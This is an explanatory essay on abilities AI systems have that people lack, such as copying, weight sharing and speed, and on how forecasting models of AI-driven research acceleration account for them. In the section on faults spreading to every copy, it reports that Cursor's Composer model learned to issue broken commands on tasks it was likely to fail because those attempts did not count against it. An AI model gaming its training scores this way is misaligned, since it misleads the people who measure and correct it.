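# Abilities AI Systems Have and Humans Lack, and How Forecasting Models Can Account for Them

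## What AI systems can do that people cannot

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are computer programs whose abilities are stored in a large file of numbers. This gives them properties that no human worker has. For example, a surgeon needs years to teach an operation to another surgeon, but a company that has trained an AI model to do a job can copy the file to another computer in minutes, where it does the job equally well. Economists and philosophers have written about such differences since the 1990s. These differences matter for forecasts of AI progress because most forecasts treat an AI system as one more worker, perhaps a fast and cheap one, and so leave out anything that no human worker could do.

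### Weights, copies and updates

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. Each one sets how strongly one small unit of the model acts on another, and together they hold what the model has learned. Large current models have hundreds of billions of weights, and some have a trillion or more. *Training* sets the weights. The model works through examples or tasks, a program scores the output, and an algorithm makes a *weight update*, shifting the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. *Inference* is the use of the trained model, which takes in text and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Forecasters count the computation for each separately, as *training compute* and *inference compute*.

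A *copy*, or *instance*, is one running process that uses a given set of weights. Thousands of copies can run from the same file at once, each on its own task. A copy holds what it reads during a task in temporary memory, and this information is normally lost when the task ends because inference doesn't change the weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, therefore describes today's models as frozen. It counts *continual learning*, lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, among the ingredients that researchers are still trying to add. *Pooled learning* also requires combining what many copies have learned so that every copy has it.

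A forecast of AI progress can give the date of one milestone, such as the year AI systems match people at most office work. A *trajectory forecast* describes how capability changes over time, before and after any such date. Genewein and colleagues divide this into the questions of how much compute will exist at each date and how that compute will translate into capability. To estimate the amount of compute, they multiply three yearly trends: about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, about 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and algorithms that need about a third of the computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. How compute translates into capability is much harder to say, and may depend on abilities that software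 has and people lack. For example, a thousand copies that learn from one another may get more out of the same chips than a thousand that each learn alone.

### Three lists of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts the possible advantages of a mind that runs on a computer into four categories. Hardware advantages are greater speed and more parallel processing. Self-improvement advantages come from the mind's access to its own code, and include better algorithms, new mental modules and a redesigned motivation system. Co-operative advantages are copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and skill transfer. Human handicaps are faults in human reasoning that a digital mind might lack.

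Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in a passage of his book *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of signals between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group of reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms. The 2026 list from Genewein and colleagues includes only advantages that grow as compute grows. The six are speed of input and output, speed of internal processing, working memory and memorisation, independence from any particular computer, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience.

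The lists overlap a good deal, but they mix two types of advantage that a forecaster has to treat differently. Some are differences of amount, where the AI system does what a person does, only faster, on a larger scale or at lower cost. A forecaster can represent these by counting each AI system as some number of workers. Others are differences of kind, or *qualitative advantages*, where the AI system does something people cannot do at all. A count of workers cannot represent these, because hiring more surgeons, for example, would not copy one surgeon's skill to every hospital overnight. The distinction is blurred in places, so the sorting below involves some judgement.

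| Advantage | Difference of | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Amount | In use |
| Size and memory | Amount | In use |
| Copying | Kind | In use |
| Editing | Kind | In use by developers; systems that redesign themselves unaided are still expected |
| Shared goals among copies | Amount, possibly kind | Mostly expected |
| Memory sharing | Kind | Routine during training; slow and narrow after release |
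| Merging | Kind | Works between copies of one model; expected between unlike minds |
| New built-in modules | Kind | Mostly expected |

### Speed, size and memory

Biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Bostrom infers that anything the brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, so brains must do most of their work in parallel. Signals in nerves travel at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be no more than 0.6 metres across, or about 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic system under the same constraint could be as large as a dwarf planet.

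These figures are for components, and they are a poor guide to the speed of a whole system, because a language model performs an enormous number of operations for every token. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on moving data between AI chips, reports running the large model DeepSeek-V3 at roughly 36 to 78 tokens a second on one type of hardware, depending on how many requests the chips handled together. At three-quarters of an English word per token, that is between ten and twenty-five times the pace of ordinary speech, which is a real advantage but far less than a factor of ten million. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, thought it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Current models come closer to that when reading than when writing, since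 they can take in several books in seconds.

Sotala notes that even a small speed advantage adds up, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month each year. The benefit of extra processors is less certain. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed the task up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If 95% of a research project can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 20 times sooner, but a million are hardly any faster because the other 5% must still be done in sequence. The same limit applies to a thousand copies of a model. The usual reply, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, and the added work is work that can run in parallel.

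AI systems can already hold much more in memory than people can. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. Composer 2.5, the programming model that *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes, accepts up to 200,000 tokens of text at once. Chunks and tokens are different units, and Bostrom warns against directly comparing working memory with computer memory, but a model with a whole codebase in its input can notice a conflict between two distant files whose contents a programmer would have to remember. Bostrom also cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits in long-term memory. A trillion weights stored at eight bits each take up 8,000 times as much.

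### Copying and editing

According to Sotala, a human takes nine months of gestation and two to three decades to become a productive worker, and raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over the first eighteen years. A copy of a digital mind costs only the use of the hardware that runs it. Shulman and Bostrom add that an operator can delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest version.

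Engineers now routinely start new copies of language models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can start new deployments of a model in seconds. In *ModelLess* (2026), a new instance can copy the weights from a healthy running instance instead of reading them from storage. An instance may act as a source only after it has produced a successful output with exactly those weights, because a copy made too early could contain empty or outdated numbers.

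The time it takes to copy a model's weights depends mainly on the network. Licker and colleagues sent the weights of Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in about 1.3 seconds. Earlier systems needed 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size, partly because they gathered the weights at one chip and broadcast them from there, so a single network connection limited the speed. In the newer design, every training chip writes its share directly into the memory of the chips that need it. Connections between separate computing clusters have less bandwidth. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter update takes 87.5 minutes with a reference method and 150 to 300 seconds with its own method, which sends compressed differences between the old and new weights.

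Once an AI system has learned a job, it can be copied, and each further copy adds only the cost of running it. Copying also allows kinds of workers that no employer can hire today. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay about simulated people, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, mentions temporary copies that run fast for one purpose and then retire at a slow speed. An operator can also save a copy partway through a task, with everything it has read so far, and later start ten continuations from that point. The number of copies a firm can run at once is still limited by its hardware.

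Copies also make good experimental subjects. A person cannot try two careers from the same starting point and compare the results. Sotala imagines a digital mind that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, alters each in a different way, tests them over a long period and deletes those the changes harmed. Companies do this on a small scale with every new release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, tests altered versions of its model Composer against the current version on real users. People make those alterations, through further training. To redesign itself, a system would have to understand its own weights well enough, a condition Sotala emphasizes. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improvement by design will be slow, and most progress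 will have to come from trial and error over many variants.

### Shared goals, merging and new modules

Large human groups waste effort because their members want different things. Sotala uses the economist Mancur Olson's analysis of free riding, in which each member has a reason to leave the work to others when everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Bostrom contrasts this with a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs that would not have this problem because they share a goal. A copy would also accept sacrifices that no employee would if it did not mind being deleted so long as the others continued.

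Identical weights do not guarantee any of this. Two copies of a current model working for opposing sides in a lawsuit will argue against each other, because much of what a model pursues comes from its instructions. The clan is better evidence of what a developer could build than of what exists now. If it did exist, it would be at the far end of a scale that already includes armies and monasteries, so the table leaves its category open.

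Merging has no human counterpart. Sotala discusses minds that join together and exchange thoughts directly, or become a single mind. The nearest equivalent in present systems is arithmetic on weights. If two copies of a model start from the same weights and then learn different things, a program can average their weights to produce one model that draws on both. This works because a given weight does the same job in both copies. That isn't true of models with different designs or separate training, so averaging cannot combine them. Bostrom made the same point about memory transfer in general, which requires both systems to use a standard format.

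New mental modules are the most speculative of these abilities. Vision takes far more computation than geometry, but people find it easier because evolution has given them specialised machinery for seeing. Bostrom and Sotala both suggest that designers could give a digital mind comparable machinery for engineering or programming. Sotala's example, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex", which would recognise that two differently written programs compute the same thing as directly as people see that a blue object is still blue under yellow or red light. Current models can use external tools such as code interpreters, but this is more like a person using a pocket calculator than having an extra sense.

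### Hinton's bandwidth argument

Memory sharing has the best-known defender of any entry, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics and did much of the early work on neural networks. His argument starts from the idea that a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which suit only that person's brain. A list of those strengths would be useless to anyone else, because other people's neurons behave a little differently and connect in other ways. So a teacher can only produce outputs, mostly sentences, and the pupil must adjust until the pupil's own outputs resemble them. Hinton (2023) calls education "a slow and painful process" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

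Copies of a digital model can share what they learn because each weight has the same function on every machine that runs the model. Suppose training one copy on some text would raise a weight from 2.4 to 2.5, while training a second copy on different text would raise the same weight to 2.6. Both copies can use the average, 2.55. If they do this for every weight, each copy gains some of what was learned from both texts. Hinton argues that this method, used with thousands of copies and thousands of sets of data, explains why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

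He estimated the difference in a June 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He said a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information, and people in conversation manage about 10 bits a second. Copies of a model that average a trillion weights exchange trillions of bits a second, which he said makes them "billions of times better" at sharing information. His figures imply a larger ratio, since a trillion divided by ten is a hundred billion. The abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, from the same month, put the advantage at "millions of times".

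The transfer times above show that the speed advantage over speech depends heavily on the network. Inside a cluster, sending a trillion eight-bit weights in 1.3 seconds means a rate of about 6 trillion bits a second, 600 billion times that of speech. The largest model file in *NeMo-DCR* is 1,121 gigabytes. If sending it between clusters takes the full 87.5 minutes, the rate is about 1.7 billion bits a second, 170 million times that of speech. Hinton's "billions" is therefore correct inside a cluster, but only his "millions" is correct between clusters.

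However, the ratio compares how much the channels can carry, which can differ from how much anyone learns through them. Most of what a full set of weights contains is already present in the copy that receives it, which is why sending only the differences saves so much time. A human listener shares a language and most of a culture with the speaker, so a hundred well-chosen bits ("the bridge is out") can change a great deal. A narrow channel may even have benefits. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people, who can process far more than they can say, have had to form deep models of the world and of one another to communicate at all, and that machines with wide channels may never need to. Training on human text seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, though whether it gives them enough is unclear. The arithmetic therefore shows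 that transmission will not hold digital learners back, but it doesn't measure how much the copies have to transmit that is worth learning.

This kind of sharing is standard during training, when many chips work on different data at the same time and combine their updates. The learning stops when the developer releases the model, so a copy that spends a day on a company's accounts does not change the weights. Cursor has begun to train its Composer model on use after release. Jackson and colleagues report that it collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into scores, computes a change to all the weights, tests the result for regressions, and releases it. One round takes about five hours. Every user's copy gets whatever the update contains, as in Hinton's description, although the copies do not learn separately and then average what they learned.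 The measured gains so far are a few per cent.

Bostrom imagined a billion copies that synchronise every hour, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. Cursor's five-hour interval is close to that, but its updates share much less, since they concern one trade and draw on signals as limited as whether a user kept an edit. A full version, in which copies in every occupation pool everything they learn on the job, is still a prediction, though Dwarkesh Patel's account of automated firms and Jacob Steinhardt's estimate of how fast parallel copies could learn both depend on it.

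### Schools, libraries and firms

People have pooled their knowledge since long before computers, by writing books, running schools and forming companies that keep their methods when the staff changes. The philosopher and computer scientist Bach argued in 2010 that corporations, governments, churches and universities are themselves intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that advanced AI would therefore make organisations stronger without changing anything in kind.

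Sotala answers that organisations can do more work in parallel as they add members but cannot do sequential thinking any faster. They cannot design new mental modules, they grow less efficient with size, and small interest groups inside them can capture their goals. He also says that they get none of the co-operative advantages of digital minds. This is too strong, since a firm with good manuals and apprenticeships does transfer skills, though not quickly. A textbook can reach a million readers on the day it appears, but each reader must then spend a year studying it.

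At Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second, twenty years of instruction, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would pass about 1.4 billion bits through that bottleneck. This is close to the billion bits that Bostrom gives for the contents of an adult's long-term memory. The network of Licker and colleagues moves as much in a quarter of a millisecond. A new copy of an AI system also starts with what the previous copy had learned, so it doesn't have to repeat the instruction as each new person does.

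Bach's objection does hold when AI systems share notes, documents and software, which Genewein and colleagues treat as the counterpart of human culture. An AI system that reads another's notes is doing what scientists do with journals. It may read a thousand times faster, but that is a difference of degree. Sharing weight updates is different in kind, because an update can transfer the sort of skill that the surgeon can show but cannot write down.

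### Shared blind spots

A thousand identical copies of a model may also all make the same mistake. Groups of people often do better than their members because the members err in different directions and the errors cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether errors also cancel among copies of a language model. They tested 15 open models, in teams of up to 30 copies, on 529 questions that call for rough estimates of unknown quantities, and collected 2.5 million answers.

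They split the error of each answer into a part that all copies of the model share on that question and a part that belongs to the single answer. Averaging reduces only the individual part. If ρ is the shared part's portion of the variation in error over all the questions, then *N* copies are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. The median value of ρ was 0.906, so thirty copies count as 30/27.3, or 1.1. A billion copies would also count as 1.1, since the expression never rises above 1/ρ. In practice a team of thirty cut the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%, where answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have cut it by 74 to 79%. Debate made matters look better than they were. Three rounds of it reduced the disagreement within teams by 93% and left the shared error where it was. All fifteen models also overestimated small quantities and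 underestimated large ones, a tendency long known in human judgement, which counts against Sotala's suggestion that digital minds might simply lack human biases.

These were small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the task was guesswork. Larger models and other tasks show a similar pattern, even among models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed the same multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Giving copies of a model different roles does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026),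 the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" played by one model correlated at 0.67 to 0.93 on all six datasets, although a "skeptic" diverged somewhat on two of them.

How much this matters depends on what the copies are used for. It nearly defeats the idea that a crowd of copies is wiser than one copy. It does much less harm where the copies divide up the work. A thousand copies that each repair a different program have no need to disagree, and their shared blind spots lower the quality of the repairs without cancelling the gain in number. Where answers are easy to check, only one needs to be right. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting provided no way to tell which answer that was. Research falls somewhere in between, because much of the labour can be divided but some choices of direction cannot be tested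 in advance. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far a group of near-identical models can gain from working together as diverse human groups do.

Memory sharing can correct an error that all the copies share. The limit that Fortuna and Bertalanič derive applies to any rule that only combines the copies' answers. It does not apply when new information comes from outside or when the model itself changes. An update drawn from many copies' experience brings in outside information and changes the model, so if one copy encounters a fact that all of them had wrong, the correction can reach every copy.

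Faults also spread to every copy of a model. Cursor at first left invalid commands out of the scores it used to train Composer. Jackson and colleagues recount that Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. In an office, this would have been one employee's bad habit, but every copy of Composer running on those weights had it until the engineers began to count broken commands as failures and retrained the model.

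## The view that AI systems should be counted as extra researchers

Forecasters who count AI systems as extra researchers account for only two of the systems' unusual abilities, speed and copying. They estimate how much research the AI systems could do, then calculate how quickly AI would improve as a result. The method comes from economics, where models of technological progress include a term for the number of researchers, and the forecasters include AI systems in that number.

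### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises. In AI forecasts, *A* usually means algorithmic efficiency, which is how much useful work an AI system does per unit of computation. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one.

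The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort lost when researchers working at the same time repeat some of one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers would improve *A* by the same percentage every year, but because β is positive, the percentage falls as *A* rises.

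A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. With AI, no one has to wait for a larger population, because better algorithms add researchers directly. If *C* is the computing power available for research, the amount of *AI labour* is

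L = C·A

When new algorithms halve the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on *A* is now *r* = 1 + λ − β. If the stock of chips stays the same, δC^λ is constant, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up when λ is greater than β, because the labour gained from each improvement then more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next.

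The table shows three cases with λ = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| β | *r* | First three doublings, in months | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 14 times the start |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 32 times the start |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 12, 10.1, 8.5 | 570 times the start |

In the bottom row, growth is *explosive*, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising. It is also *singular*, since the shrinking doubling times add up to 75 months, when the formula gives infinite efficiency. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite efficiency. The usual view is that some limit will apply first, but that the curve could fit well over a large range of capability before then.

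The infinity also depends on the choice of formula. Ord shows that if d*A*/d*t* were proportional to *A* log *A* instead of a power of *A*, growth would be explosive but would never reach infinity at a finite date. (He also argues that singular growth requires the time AI takes to build better AI to shrink towards zero.)

### Counting brains and tasks

Early forecasts did not use this equation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and when developers would have that much effective compute. She in effect treated an AI worker as one artificial brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

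Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept the brain as a guide to the computation required, but added the effect of AI on research. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. The model treats an AI worker as a share of the tasks plus the computing power to carry them out. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up. Algorithms then improve according to an equation like Jones's, and effective compute rises, which lets AI take over more tasks.

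With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The Full Takeoff Model covers more than most of its successors. Davidson and Houlden (2025) note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that it includes hardware research, rising spending on compute and partial automation, whereas their own model covers only software progress after full automation. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, also includes the wider economy.

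### Fixed chips and automated researchers

The narrower approach is a *software-only model*, in which AI improves its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed or follows a preset path. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses this model to examine whether AI progress could accelerate without new hardware. If it could, limits on chip production would not prevent very rapid progress.

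Their toy example assumes that every AI system writes one research paper a month. The systems never become better researchers, but they come to need less hardware. One system writes two papers in two months, which doubles efficiency, so the same hardware can now run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them. If the doubling after that needs eighteen, four systems take four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If the number of papers doubles each time, progress stays at the same pace, because the number of systems doubles too.

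To find out which case applies to real software, Eth and Davidson estimate how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. They also call this number *r*, but it corresponds to λ/β in the notation above, not to 1 + λ − β. Both measures pass 1 when λ equals β. Here λ/β is called the *returns* to research to distinguish it from the other measure.

Epoch AI's central estimate of the returns for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to about 1 to 4 because these studies miss improvements in what AI can do and in how people use a trained model. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for their experiments, which researchers with a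 fixed supply of chips would lack.

Both corrections are judgements, and each is large enough to move an estimate of the returns from one side of 1 to the other. Eth and Davidson therefore put the chance of accelerating progress on fixed hardware at only 30% to 60%, assuming that nobody acts to slow it down. Even if progress slowed over time, it could be fast for a while. If software improved twofold in the first month and the returns were 0.7, it would still improve about thirtyfold in a year.

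The number of AI workers depends on the available hardware. Eth and Davidson calculate that the chips used to train a leading model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. It grows because training a model with a hundred times more computation typically makes it need only ten times more to run. But they warn that the earliest systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

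Davidson and Houlden define the workforce more exactly, replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Because researchers also need computing power for experiments, they replace *L* in the equation with a mixture of labour and compute, *L*^α *C*^(1−α). If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and the returns fall from λ/β to λα/β. Their estimates of the returns range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

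They also cap software efficiency at somewhere between a million and ten million billion times its starting level, and lower the returns as software approaches that ceiling. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The ten-year estimate depends on where they put the ceiling, which they say involves considerable guesswork.

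### Coding and research taste

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides an AI researcher's abilities into two skills. One is coding, which lets a company run its experiments faster. The other is *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions, pick useful experiments and learn from the results. The group prefers measuring taste to counting workers because it expects better taste to drive most of any intelligence explosion.

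Its milestones compare AI with the staff of a leading AI company. An Automated Coder could replace all the company's human coders while using 5% of its computing power. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human researcher's research taste, using 1% of the company's computing power for that part of the job, so the company no longer needs its human researchers. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. Further milestones, which the group calculates much more roughly, apply the same comparisons to nearly all cognitive work.

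This accounts for the quality of AI workers as well as their number. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimates that the best researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. A Superintelligent AI Researcher, two such steps above the best human, would get sixteen times as much value as the best human if each step multiplied the value by four again. That figure is extrapolated from differences among people, since nobody has observed a researcher that good.

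In the group's median case in December 2025, better taste alone was not enough for explosive growth, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings became faster. The model also includes a growing supply of compute, which follows a preset path regardless of what AI achieves.

The group says its model leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and the automation of the wider economy. Its members correct for this by hand. Partly for that reason, Lifland raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts later, capped the length of each simulated run, drawing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. These adjustments are large, and they depend on intuition, while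 the rest of the forecast uses explicit equations.

The forecasts themselves have moved a good deal:

- In December 2025, the new model put superhuman coding about five years later than the group's model from April of that year.
- By April 2026, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.
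- In August, the forecasts became slightly earlier again, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group also began to specify that they apply if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.
- In November, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress down.

Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then given only a 50% chance of that milestone before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*,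 a scenario that many readers had thought too fast.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter concerns *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, and whether each doubling of it gets easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, drops time horizon and uses only eight parameters. Its equation is

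dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

*S* is the efficiency of software, which Ord calls *A*. *L* is human labour only, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much progress comes from more labour and more compute. When AI does three quarters of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the remaining quarter, so each of those tasks gets four times as much human work. In the model, AI workers therefore contribute only by saving people time. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that it never delays the research, so extra copies make no difference unless they can take over another task.

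More human attention has only a modest effect on the pace of research. Kwa's ranges imply that α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. At α = 0.2, automating 99% of the tasks multiplies the labour on each remaining task by a hundred but makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Much of the remaining speedup comes from rapid growth in compute. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

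The most important uncertainties are β and the amount of progress it takes to automate more tasks. Within Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. He assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, regardless of AI's abilities. AI therefore cannot speed up the growth of the chip stock in this model by designing better chips or making the economy richer.

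Kwa's result is only partly independent support for the AI Futures Project's early forecasts. His assumptions are deliberately more cautious (he never lets AI automate every task, for example), but he took his parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking around, so the two forecasts share many of the same guesses. Their agreement shows that the conclusion holds under different equations, but it is weaker evidence that the inputs are right.

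### A thousand copies or a thousandfold speed

The formula *L* = *C*·*A* gives the same *L* for a thousand copies working at human speed as for one copy working a thousand times as fast. Both then enter the research equation as a thousand researchers working in parallel, although their output would be very different.

Suppose *N* copies each work *s* times as fast as a person. Everything the group does in *s* days at human speed now takes one day, so the speed multiplies the whole rate of progress:

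dA/dt = δ s N^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ applies only to the number of copies. With λ = 0.5, a thousand copies at human speed make progress about 32 times as fast as one researcher, because they duplicate work and have to wait for one another's results. One copy at a thousand times human speed makes progress a thousand times as fast, since it finishes each step before it starts the next. A value of 0.5 is reasonable here because, in the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo finds that multiplying the number of coders by some factor has about the same effect as multiplying their speed by the square root of that factor.

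Counting speed as extra workers greatly lowers the estimated speed-up from Davidson and Houlden's workforce of 30 copies at 30 times human speed. If a forecaster counts the copies as 900 workers in place of one, research speeds up by a factor of 30, the square root of 900. If the forecaster keeps speed separate, the factor is 30 times the square root of 30, or 164. The real gain would be much smaller because neither figure includes experiments, which need chips and take time however fast the researcher thinks. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for the initial speed-up is a factor of 8. A developer also cannot freely exchange copies for speed, since a model has a maximum speed on any given chip.

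AI systems may also duplicate less work than people do. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to face a smaller penalty for working in parallel, because an operator can copy a system that already has the plan, and the copies can share databases in a way that people cannot share memories. A smaller penalty would raise λ. If β is 0.55, for example, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves *r* from 0.95 to 1.05, which turns slowing growth into explosive growth. A forecaster who takes λ from studies of human scientists may therefore predict the wrong kind of growth as well as the wrong date. The AI Futures Model nevertheless applies the same penalty to people and AI systems.

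### What a forecaster can measure

The main practical advantage of counting human equivalents is that people can measure them. Researchers can estimate how quickly algorithms have improved and how many people worked on them. Companies can compare how long a job takes with and without AI. A forecaster who added a term for pooled learning would have far less data for setting its value.

In their August forecast, for example, Lifland and colleagues estimated *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolated its growth. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, thought that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and expected an Automated Coder when uplift reached 20. For uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The AI Futures Project found that two other methods, one based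 on time horizon and the other on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates.

Measurements of coding uplift are still poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which is probably too high because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the other two numbers stay the same, starting from 4 gives a forecast of September 2027 for the Automated Coder, and starting from 1.04 gives 2030. A good study of coding uplift would greatly narrow this range. This is a strength of the approach, because it is much less clear what study would show how many human researchers a new kind of mind is worth.

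### Is the result a lower bound?

Forecasters who use this approach know that AI systems have other advantages. Eth and Davidson leave out saved backups, round-the-clock work and the ability to assign more or faster copies to the most important tasks, and argue this makes their analysis conservative. They add that AI should already be much better than experts at many research tasks by the time it can match them at the ones that are hardest to automate.

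Ord makes a similar point about intelligence. In these equations AI only makes itself cheaper to run, but at every stage it could also work on becoming more intelligent. The best strategy would presumably do both, so the equations give something like a lower bound on how fast AI could improve.

This reasoning works for advantages that a developer is free to ignore, because an extra option cannot make the best strategy worse, but it doesn't work for obstacles, which these models have also left out. The model behind *AI 2027* did not properly allow for ideas getting harder to find, and it had no term for experiment compute. When the AI Futures Project corrected how it treated early automation, including the missing diminishing returns, the change delayed the predicted coding milestone by about two years. Adding experiment compute delayed it by about another year. In August 2026 the group added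 the time it takes to train each new model, which slowed the later stages too. Blind spots shared by copies would be another obstacle.

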